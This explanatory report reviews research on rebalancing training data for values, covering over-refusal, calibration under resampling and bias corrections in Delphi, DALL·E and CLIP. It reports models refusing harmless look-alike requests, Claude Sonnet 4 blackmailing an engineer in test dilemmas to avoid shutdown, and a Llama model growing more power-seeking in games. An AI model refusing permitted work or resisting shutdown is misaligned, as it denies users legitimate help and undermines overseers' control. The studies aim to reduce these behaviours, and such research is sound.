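If counts are an unreliable way to set priorities, a curator could state the priorities in the training data instead. Nie, Mai and colleagues did this with survey questions in *Survey-to-Behavior* (2025). They wrote 594 statements expressing 20 values, such as keeping promises to friends, and had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rate each one's importance from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned each model on its own ratings, except that every statement about a chosen value now had a low rating, such as 1. The number of examples about each value stayed the same, so the model could learn that the chosen value mattered less only from the ratings.

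On statements held back from training, the chosen value's rating fell by about 2 points on average in all three models. Ratings of the other values moved by only 0.12 to 0.21 points. This spillover is much smaller than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but these models were explicitly trained to keep the other ratings the same.

The new priorities carried over to behaviour more in some models than in others. Nie and colleagues asked the models to judge real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and scored how far the judgments moved in the expected direction. The average was 11.4 points for Qwen3, 2.9 for Llama 3.1 and 0.9 for Falcon3. These scores overstate the change because they generally count the same shift in probability twice, as a loss for one verdict and a gain for another.

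Models sometimes rated a value lower after training but favoured it more when judging disputes. Falcon3 rated personal security 2.2 points lower, yet its judgments moved slightly towards people who had put their own security first. Nie and colleagues found a likely reason for one value, getting along with others. The training statements were mostly about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the disputes were about boundaries and difficult relationships. Training had changed what the models said about manners without teaching them what the value meant in those disputes.

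Changing several ratings at once also affected how some models played text adventure games. Qwen3 sought power about a fifth less when its ratings for power were low and its ratings for concern and dependability were higher. Falcon3 hardly changed. Llama 3.1 became more power-seeking and broke more moral rules after training with ratings meant to maximise its game score, but its score fell.

### Explaining the reasons

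Unlike a single rating, which applies to every situation, a reason can explain when a value should come first. "Tell her the novel is dull, because she is about to quit her job to write full time" puts honesty ahead of kindness and suggests that the answer would be different if she were keeping her job.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested the effect of adding reasons. They used Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas designed to tempt it, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted. This reduced its average misbehaviour rate across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

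The researchers then generated new responses to such dilemmas, with temporary instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about ethics and explain itself. The assistant still resisted every time, but now it discussed its values instead of ignoring the temptation. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in every dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

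Reasons also helped when the training examples looked nothing like the test. In one dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was about 1 percent with the full procedure, but 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

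These experiments measured misbehaviour, not how the model ranked its values, and they all used one company's models. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, written reflections on norms changed a model's ranking of values, but that experiment varied when the reflections appeared, not whether they gave reasons.

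Adding reasons may also have changed the frequencies of values. The most effective instructions told the assistant to be open about its reasoning and to oppose deception, so the new answers probably mentioned honesty and transparency more often than the old ones. Keeping the number of examples at 8,000 doesn't control for that. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to build two datasets that mention each value equally often, include reasons in only one of them, and test a model trained on each with conflicts between those values.

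## Does oversampling a norm make a model apply it where it does not belong?

Rebalancing might make a model misjudge when a norm applies, even if it doesn't change the model's priorities. Rebalancing changes how often a norm appears in training, and a learner uses that frequency to judge how likely the norm is to apply in a new case.

Statisticians call it a prior shift when a category becomes more or less common but its members look the same as before. Resampling whole texts has roughly this effect, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on an ideal learner.

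### What Bayes' rule predicts

Suppose loyalty is at stake in 2 percent of the requests that an assistant receives, and a curator copies examples until it is at stake in 50 percent of the training cases. The odds that loyalty is at stake in a particular case x depend on how well the details fit and on how common such cases are:

$$\frac{P(\text{at stake}\mid x)}{P(\text{not at stake}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{at stake})}{P(x\mid\text{not at stake})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

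Here π is the share of cases in which loyalty is at stake. Copying examples leaves the first fraction on the right unchanged but raises the second from 2/98 to 1, so the learned odds are 49 times too high in every case.

Suppose a user wants help turning down a job offer from a former boss, and the true chance that loyalty matters to the question is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. After balanced training, the model's odds become 49 to 19, a probability of 72 percent.

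| True chance that loyalty is at stake | Learned chance, sampling exponent 0.5 | Learned chance, sampling exponent 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 27% | 72% |
| 20% | 64% | 92% |

Milder flattening causes a smaller error. An exponent of 0.5 raises loyalty's share of the training cases from 2 to 12.5 percent and multiplies the odds by 7.

After balanced training, the learner can still tell which cases are more likely to involve loyalty. But if it mentions loyalty whenever it estimates a greater than 50 percent chance that loyalty is at stake, it will do so in every case where the true chance is above 2 percent.

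Flattening several norms at once also makes a learner miss the common ones. In the imaginary corpus, 90 percent of the texts are about honesty and 0.1 percent are about loyalty. Suppose one text has a 90 percent chance of being about honesty, a 9 percent chance of being about avoiding harm and a 1 percent chance of being about loyalty. Training on equal shares would multiply each chance by the value's new share divided by its old one, with the results rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The learner would then give loyalty an 83 percent chance and honesty 8 percent.

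Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Raising loyalty whenever the chance that it applies is above 2 percent would be the right policy if missing it were 49 times as bad as raising it needlessly. For some norms, such as those about preventing deaths, a ratio like that may be reasonable. But when a curator flattens the data, the ratio depends only on how rare each norm was, so the learner applies the rarest norms on the weakest evidence, whether or not they are important.

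### Undoing the shift

Someone who knows the real share and the training share can correct the learned probability p:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,s},\qquad r=\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}},\quad s=\frac{1-\pi_{\text{real}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

In the loyalty example r is 0.04 and s is 1.96, which turns 72 percent back into 5.

The formula is exact only if rebalancing changed nothing except how common the category is, and if the learner's probabilities matched its training data. It also requires the category's real share, which is hard to find for values because it varies so much between sources.

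Preserving natural frequencies gives a model the right prior only if the source resembles the situations in which people will use the model. If a norm matters in 5 percent of real conversations but in only 0.5 percent of the corpus, a model trained on the corpus's own proportions will tend to fail to apply it when it matters.

Language models usually write an answer without first stating how likely it is that a norm applies, so there may be no probability to correct for oversampling.

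### Rebalanced classifiers overestimate what was rare

Classifiers that predict disease give a probability that doctors can check against what happened to the patients. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten medical prediction tasks, with data from 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data so that half the cases had the outcome being predicted, but kept the original proportions in the test data.

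Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk. The usual measure of this is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient with the outcome than to one without it, and its median change was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the balancing method. But the predicted probabilities became less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose by a median of between 0.029 and 0.080. For coronary artery disease, copying the rare cases left the ranking measure at 0.76 but raised the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201.

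Bayes' rule also predicts the size of the error. Andersen and colleagues didn't test this prediction, but their measure of systematic overestimation allows a rough check. The table shows how many times too high the odds should be according to Bayes' rule, and how many times too high they were.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Predicted factor | After removing common cases | After copying rare cases |
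|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | 21 | 24 | 2.5 |
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 4.0% | 24 | 31 | 26 |

Most of these figures are close to the prediction. The main exception is the model of deaths in intensive care, where copying had far less effect than removing cases. That model may have fitted its training data so closely that copies added little, much as loss weights can lose their effect in large networks. The prediction is also less accurate for some of the other datasets, including two where the models badly overestimated risk even without balancing.

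A simpler way to catch more of the rare cases is to train the model on the original data and act at a lower predicted risk. Andersen and colleagues recommend this where accurate probabilities matter. They tested only complete balancing, and they say partial balancing might do less damage.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar pattern with two kinds of model built from many decision trees. Calibration error, the typical gap between a predicted probability and how often the outcome occurs at that prediction, rose from 0.052 with the original data to 0.064 after copying rare cases and 0.186 after removing common ones.

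Removing cases did harm partly because it left too little data. In the most lopsided dataset, with 70 common cases for every rare one, balancing left only about 50 training examples, and calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly. But removal also raised the error from 0.022 to 0.123 in a dataset that still had thousands of examples.

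### When the added examples are synthetic

A curator can also make new examples instead of copying or removing existing ones. For tables of numbers, the standard method is SMOTE, introduced in 2002. It takes a rare example, picks one of its nearest rare neighbours, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. From two patients aged 60 and 70, it might create one aged 64 whose other measurements also fall between theirs.

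The evidence for the method is weaker than its popularity suggests. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that new variants beat the original in 79 percent of the decided comparisons in the papers that proposed them. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tune the decision threshold.

SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly in Liu's experiments, raising the average error from 0.052 to 0.061. But the formula for undoing a prior shift didn't repair the damage. With gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to fix earlier errors, the formula raised the error from 0.090 to 0.096. In one dataset it more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082.

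Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes what the rare examples look like as well as how many there are. This would also change the first fraction in Bayes' rule, which a formula based only on shares can't correct for. Figures from Andersen and colleagues fit this explanation. For undiagnosed diabetes, balancing with SMOTE made one model's odds about 6 times too high, while a pure prior shift would have made them 24 times too high. Dividing the odds by 24 would have turned an overestimate into an underestimate. For coronary artery disease, SMOTE produced almost the full predicted shift, so the size of the effect also depends on the model and the data.

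Recalibrating on real cases did work, reducing the error from 0.090 to 0.026. Liu set aside some of the original data, checked how often the outcome occurred at each level of predicted risk, and adjusted the predictions to match.

None of these studies used text, but by analogy, synthetic texts about values probably cause more than a prior shift. A language model asked for 24,900 stories about loyalty might write mostly about soldiers and old friends, and use the word "loyalty" in nearly every story. A model trained on them could treat a question about a supermarket's loyalty card as being about loyalty, yet miss the loyalty at stake in one about a colleague who stays silent. The curator couldn't work out the size or even the direction of the error from the number of stories added, and would have to test the model on real conversations that people had labeled for whether loyalty was at stake.

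### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal is the best-studied case of a language model misapplying a norm. It often appears after developers add examples of an assistant declining harmful requests.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, so refusals made up less than 5 percent of the data. Two of the models responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful prompts but declined over 20 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

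Throughout training, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together. For part of training, the smallest model had about a 10 percent chance of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms. This general rise looks like a prior shift, because refusals had become more common and the model gave them a higher probability for all kinds of requests. But a prior shift alone doesn't explain why look-alikes became a particular problem.

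Lu and colleagues explain the extra effect by how much the prompts have in common inside the model. Training on one prompt changes the model's parameters, which also changes its answers to other prompts. If x is a harmful training prompt and x′ is another prompt, then roughly

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\;\propto\;K(x',x)$$

where K measures how far the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. They measured K for small samples of prompts and found that it was high between harmful prompts and their look-alikes. It also stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning, so ordinary safety training didn't teach the model to separate the two groups.

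A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how similarity and quantity together determine whether a model refuses. Suppose a harmless look-alike has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 1,000 refused prompts and 0.02 to each of the 20,000 ordinary ones. The push towards refusing is 600 and the push towards answering is 400, so the model refuses. Another 250 ordinary examples would add only 5 to the push towards answering, while 250 answered look-alikes with a similarity of 0.9 would add 225, raising it to 625, and the model would answer.

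### More safety data doesn't have a fixed effect

Equal amounts of different safety data can have very different effects, which suggests that the share of safety data does not determine over-refusal by itself. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on seven tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. A version of Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 20 percent of harmful requests after training on the tasks alone. Adding random examples from the Aegis dataset reduced this to 7.5 percent, but adding the same number from BeaverTails raised it to 59 percent.

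Zhang and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails contains noisy or low-quality examples. When they selected refusals from it that addressed weaknesses in the model's own answers, the unsafe rate was 14 percent. The choice of examples therefore made a large difference, even with the share and source fixed.

They also varied the share of safety data during training on school mathematics. Better safety generally came with more over-refusal, as a prior shift would suggest. But larger shares of BeaverTails made the models less safe, and adding more Aegis data beyond a small amount sometimes did too.

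The effect of quantity may also level off early. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared training on random samples of 2,400 safety examples with training on the full datasets. A Llama model refused 52 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones after training on 2,400 examples from one dataset, and 49 percent after training on all 19,000. With another dataset, it refused 48 percent after 2,400 examples and 51 percent after all 26,000. They also cite earlier work in which using more than 2,000 safety examples increased over-refusal, so much of the effect may already have been present in the smaller samples.

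### A repeated phrase can do the damage

How an assistant refuses may matter more than how often it refuses. Most answers in safety datasets begin with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the harmful requests the same but made one version of the answers with only the stock refusal and another with only the explanation. They then fine-tuned models on 256 of these examples and 1,024 ordinary ones.

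A Llama model trained on the usual two-part answers properly answered 39 percent of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words. When trained on the explanations alone, it properly answered 71 percent. Another test showed a smaller gain, from 41 to 60 percent. The share of safety examples was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

The number of safety examples did matter for one kind of answer:

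| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |

The percentages are the share of XSTest questions that the Llama model answered. Adding more bare refusals to the training data halved that share, while using four times as many explanations did not change it.

These results are compatible with the prior-shift account, but they suggest that the shift applies to a particular response rather than to the norm as a whole. A stock refusal is nearly the same every time, so each example makes that one response more likely. Explanations differ from request to request, so no single response becomes much more likely. The 1,024 explanations express the norm against harm just as often as the 1,024 refusals do, without causing the extra over-refusal.

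When Kim and Kim put the same friendly phrase, "Thank you for asking!", before every explanation, the Llama model answered only 44 percent of the XSTest questions. It answered 55 percent when they replaced the standard refusal with 15 differently worded ones, followed by explanations. It answered 80 percent when the explanations named the particular danger, compared with 66 percent when they were general remarks about "such a request".

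In another experiment, they added stock refusals only to the training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless questions about shooting, such as photography questions, down from 88 percent. The same happened with "drug", "kill", "steal" and "money". The effect wasn't entirely confined to the chosen word, because answers to harmless questions about money also fell from 60 to 42 percent when the refusals came with any of the other four words. Still, the experiment shows that a model can attach a norm to a word instead of to the situations where the norm matters.

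Texts about values could have the same weakness. If every added text about loyalty ends with "a true friend would never do that", a model may learn to give that verdict whenever someone mentions a friend. The risk should be lower if each text explains why its case is a matter of loyalty, though nobody has tested this for loyalty.

### Contrast examples

Another remedy is to add cases where a norm seems to apply but doesn't. For safety norms, these are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

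Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a safety dataset of 1,000 harmful requests, with answers that included reasoning from written policies. Models trained on it became much safer but refused too many harmless questions. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and added 915 of these with suitable answers. Averaged over two models, appropriate compliance with harmless requests rose from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, while the safety rate fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.

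This result may mean that the models learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that they simply became more willing to answer everything. The additions also cut the share of harmful requests in the safety data from 100 to 52 percent, which would favour the second explanation. A comparison with 915 ordinary harmless requests would have helped show which explanation is right.

Changes in the odds of answering roughly indicate whether a model learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. If it just became more willing to answer in general, the odds should rise by about the same factor for both. If it learned the difference, they should rise more for harmless requests.

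| Change to the training | Harmless requests answered | Change in odds | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 915 look-alikes added | 69% to 78% | × 1.6 | 6% to 10% | × 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues: look-alikes as half of 2,400 examples | 48% to 72% | × 2.8 | 2% to 4% | × 2.0 |
| Lu and colleagues: separate training on the difference | 72% to 88% | × 2.9 | 5% to 6% | × 1.2 |
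| Kim and Kim: stock refusals removed | 40% to 65% | × 2.8 | 21% to 20% | × 0.9 |

The studies used different models and tests, so only large differences between the rows are informative. In the first row the two factors are almost equal, which is what a general shift towards answering would produce. The second row suggests a mixture of both effects. Li and colleagues also chose their safety examples to cover many kinds of risk, so the look-alikes may explain only part of the result. In the last two rows, the models answered many more harmless requests with little or no overall loss of safety, although Kim and Kim found that unsafe answers rose from 2 to 6 percent on one simpler test.

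For the third row, Lu and colleagues added a stage before the usual safety training. In it, they trained a model to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently, without teaching it any answers. They then trained it on the same 1,000 refusals as before. The percentages in the table are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tests that weren't the source of the look-alikes used in training. The extra stage slightly reduced the models' scores on some tests of general knowledge.

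The simpler method of adding the look-alikes directly to the safety training data raised the Qwen model's average on the same four tests from 72 to 78 percent but did not change the other two models' averages. Direct additions therefore don't always teach a distinction that carries over to new cases.

The effect of contrast examples depends on which cases they cover. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 15,000 training examples across 44 sensitive topics, with answers that separate the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one. Fine-tuning on them reduced needless refusals. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half of the paper's test questions.

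Li and colleagues used this test and XSTest to compare two training sets that contain look-alikes. The Llama model trained on their own small set refused 35 percent of the XSTest questions but only 11 percent of the FalseReject ones. The model trained on WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples, refused 6 percent of the XSTest questions and 49 percent of the FalseReject ones. Each model had learned where the norm stops applying for some kinds of request but not for others.

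For loyalty, contrast examples might include an employee who leaves for a better job after giving proper notice, or a shopper who changes supermarkets. A curator raising loyalty's share of the training data could write some of these alongside cases where loyalty is at stake. Counting both as "texts about loyalty" would hide that they push the model in opposite directions.

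## What happened when curators rebalanced moral and social data?

Between 2018 and 2024, several teams rebalanced moral or social data and published the results. They worked with rude comments, everyday moral judgments, and pictures of men and women. None tried to give values such as honesty and loyalty equal coverage, but they changed their data in similar ways, and some of the changes had side effects that a curator of values could also run into.

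### Identity terms in toxic comments

An early classifier for toxic comments, meaning ones rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The mistake resembles over-refusal, since the classifier reacted to a word regardless of the sentence's meaning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to fix it by balancing the training data, which came from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles.

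Dixon and colleagues found that "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all 127,820 comments. If about 10 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in their test data, then nearly 60 percent of the training comments containing the word were toxic, so the classifier could use the word as some evidence of toxicity.

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all of them harmless. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing that term down to the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 passages picked at random.

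They tested the classifiers on 77,000 invented sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", with different identity terms in the gap. Their main measure, how unevenly false alarms were spread across the terms, fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones. On ordinary comments, the targeted version was practically as accurate as the original. The rate of missed insults also became a little more even across terms, so the additions don't seem to have taught the classifier to excuse insults about particular groups.

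The correction mainly changed verdicts, or how often a mention of gay people came with a "toxic" label, but it also changed the topic's share of the data. By the same arithmetic, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to the usual 10 percent or so requires adding roughly 3,200 harmless texts, which makes the word about six times as common.

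The random control can't separate the two changes, because random articles seldom mention these terms. A curator could test topic share alone by making six copies of every comment that contains "gay". This probably wouldn't help, because nearly 60 percent of the copies would be toxic, as in the originals.

Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) followed up with a large test set of real comments, in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity, and used it to look for subtler biases in public classifiers.

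### Delphi and its users' questions

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that predicts people's moral judgments. It rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples of crowdworkers' judgments (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021, revised 2022).

One source, Social Chemistry, supplied 87 percent of the examples. Its situations come from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Online posts labelled for social biases such as racism and sexism made up only 1.7 percent, although the team had included them to counter those biases.

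Part of the imbalance came from how Jiang and colleagues prepared the data. They turned each rule from Social Chemistry into as many as six examples by rephrasing it as a question, adding context or reversing the judgment. Each post about social bias became only two. If they had counted every original item once, the posts would have made up about 5 percent of the data.

Soon after the release, visitors to its website got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. For a new version, Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues added 78,131 of the visitors' queries to the data. About 13,000 related to gender, 16,000 to race and 30,000 to other identities, such as religion and nationality. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the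 added queries as ones that Delphi had answered wrongly.

At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The team kept every annotator's answer, even when the annotators disagreed. This produced about 200,000 new examples, roughly one in eight of those used for training.

To measure bias, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error.

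| Identity group | Delphi's errors | Delphi+'s errors |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |

Across 8,094 statements, total errors fell from about 105 to about 55. The increase for religion is probably from one error to two, so it isn't good evidence of harm. On the original kinds of moral question, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

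Giving identity a larger share of the data may not explain the drop in errors, because the new examples also came with corrected answers and the team didn't test the two changes separately. They could have done so by training one version on the same queries with Delphi's original answers. If errors had fallen just as much, the improvement would have come from the larger share.

The gains also don't closely follow the number of queries added. The error rate for gender was already zero on this test, so the 13,000 added queries about gender couldn't lower it. The biggest improvement was for socio-economic status, though it isn't clear how many of the new queries were about it.

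Changing the wording of the test had a larger effect than changing the data. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether poor people "should have" a right, the original Delphi's error rate was 0.19 percent. Many of its errors on the first test therefore seem to have been descriptions of a world where poor people often can't exercise their rights, not judgments that they don't deserve them. A curator who had seen only the first test might have concluded that the training data gave too little weight to equality and added far more text about it than the model needed.

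Another of their experiments suggests that the range of situations in the data matters more than the number of examples. They trained a smaller model on simple actions alone, such as "speaking", which made up about 7 percent of the data. They trained another on a random 1 percent of the data, which also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the smaller but more varied set was more accurate (89.7 percent compared with 87.1 percent).

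The 2025 work also includes an alternative to rebalancing. Delphi had judged "performing genocide" to be okay "if it creates jobs", apparently because creating jobs is usually presented as good. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that breaks a case into parts, judges each part using both Delphi and written rules such as "do not kill", and then looks for the most consistent overall judgment. With a written rule, a curator doesn't have to guess how many examples a model needs to reject genocide regardless of any benefit attached to it.

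### How a filter removed women from the data

OpenAI wanted to keep the proportions of men and women in its data for DALL·E 2, an image generator it announced in 2022, but changed them by accident.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, including many harmless images. To see the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

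OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. It suggested that the difference may have arisen because the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and because the filters were more likely to flag a picture if it showed a woman.

These figures seem too small to explain what happened to the CEOs. If 60 percent of the original pictures of CEOs showed men, removing 14 percent of the women and 6 percent of the men would raise that to only 62 percent. The filters may have hit some kinds of picture much harder than others. The model may also have exaggerated the majority, as language models did with partisan survey answers in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

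OpenAI corrected the imbalance with loss weights. Its example is a dataset of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and doubling the loss weight of each dog picture restores the balance.

Real pictures don't divide so neatly, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a given picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one. It then gave each remaining picture x the weight

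$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{full}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 percent chance of having come from the full data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The company deliberately used a weak classifier that could detect only broad categories the filters had made rarer, such as pictures of women, because a strong one might have learned exactly what the filters remove.

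After reweighting, the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, it produced images much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the problem.

The company corrected towards natural frequencies rather than equal ones. It did not address the bias in the original data, which it described as a difficult problem outside the scope of the work. A model that matched that data perfectly would still draw more male CEOs than female ones.

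For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It says this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. The looser filters may not be the cause, because OpenAI reports similar biases in DALL·E 2 and the pictures also depend on what users requested.

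OpenAI addressed this after training by having ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe more varied people. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. So a correction can affect cases it shouldn't even if nobody changes the training data.

### Balancing men and women in CLIP models

The largest experiment of this kind, *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), trained more than 150 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. It trained some on natural data, some on data balanced by perceived gender, and some on one and then the other.

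They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. Association bias is the gap between how often a label, such as an occupation, appears with members of a group and how often it appears with everyone else. In symbols, the largest gaps are

$$\max_k\,\big|\pi_k-P(s_k)\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{k,r}\,\big|P(y_r\mid s_k)-P(y_r\mid \text{not } s_k)\big|$$

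where s is membership of a group, π the target share and y an occupation.

Suppose a dataset has 80 pictures of men, including 8 pilots, and 20 pictures of women, including 1 pilot. If the target is half men and half women, the representation bias is 0.3. Pilots make up 10 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, so the association bias is 0.05. Showing each picture of a woman four times makes the numbers of men and women equal, but the association bias stays at 0.05. Representation bias is roughly like topic share, and association bias is roughly like verdict share.

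To reduce both biases, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues calculated a weight q between 0 and 1 for each picture and used it to decide how likely they were to keep the picture. The weights had to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\big]\approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\big]\approx 0$$

The left condition holds when the group has its target share of the remaining pictures. The right condition holds when the group also has that share within each occupation, so that half the remaining pilots are women. The researchers could meet these conditions while keeping 90 percent of the data.

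### Recent data and total exposure

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained each CLIP model on a billion captioned pictures. They switched some models between natural and balanced data after 10 or 90 percent of training, which let them see how quickly each bias appeared and disappeared.

The test for representation bias was whether the models favoured "man" over "woman" as a label for 8,000 general pictures, few of which showed people. The result depended heavily on the last data a model had seen, even when that was only a tenth of its training. A short final stage on balanced data therefore removed much of the bias, and one on natural data brought it back.

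The researchers measured association bias by comparing how strongly the models linked occupations with pictures of men and of women. This bias fell gradually as models saw more balanced data, whether that data came first or last, and rose with longer training on natural data. The researchers recommend balancing the data from the start, because fine-tuning removes less of the bias.

If values work the same way, flattening the last stage of training could quickly change how readily a model mentions loyalty but have much less effect on what it associates with loyalty. A model that had learned to connect loyalty mainly with soldiers might mention it more often but still associate it mostly with soldiers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the order of the texts did matter, since reflections on norms changed the ranking of values only when they appeared from the start. The two experiments had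 different results on whether order matters, but neither gives much reason to rely on a brief correction at the end of training.

### When more balancing made things worse

Removing a direct link from the data may leave an indirect one. A CLIP model might still connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this by also balancing gender across related things that a language model had suggested, such as computers and briefcases.

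These extra conditions reduced representation bias further, especially in some larger models, but association bias was worse than with balancing alone. The researchers think this happened because no selection of pictures could satisfy all the conditions exactly, so the algorithm gave up some of the balance between gender and occupation to get closer to the rest.

A curator of values could easily run into the same problem. It is fairly simple to make honesty and loyalty equally common overall, but it may be impossible with the available texts to make them equally common in every genre, period and type of relationship while also keeping the outcome of every conflict the same. Each added condition then weakens the most important ones, unless the curator gives those a higher priority.

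Balancing also generally made the models better at classifying pictures but worse at retrieval, which means matching pictures with their captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both changes to the number of people in the data. Their method had removed some pictures of people, which left relatively more pictures of everything else. Common classification tests show few people, but more than 40 percent of the pictures in one of the main retrieval tests include them.

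Balancing didn't always have this drawback. The researchers also trained a newer kind of model, SigLIP, on ten billion examples from which they had removed pictures with badly matching captions. There, balancing with the extra conditions slightly improved every reported score. For instance, the share of cases where the right caption was among the model's top five guesses rose from 86.0 to 87.1 percent. The model, the data quality and the amount of training all changed, so it's unclear which made the difference.

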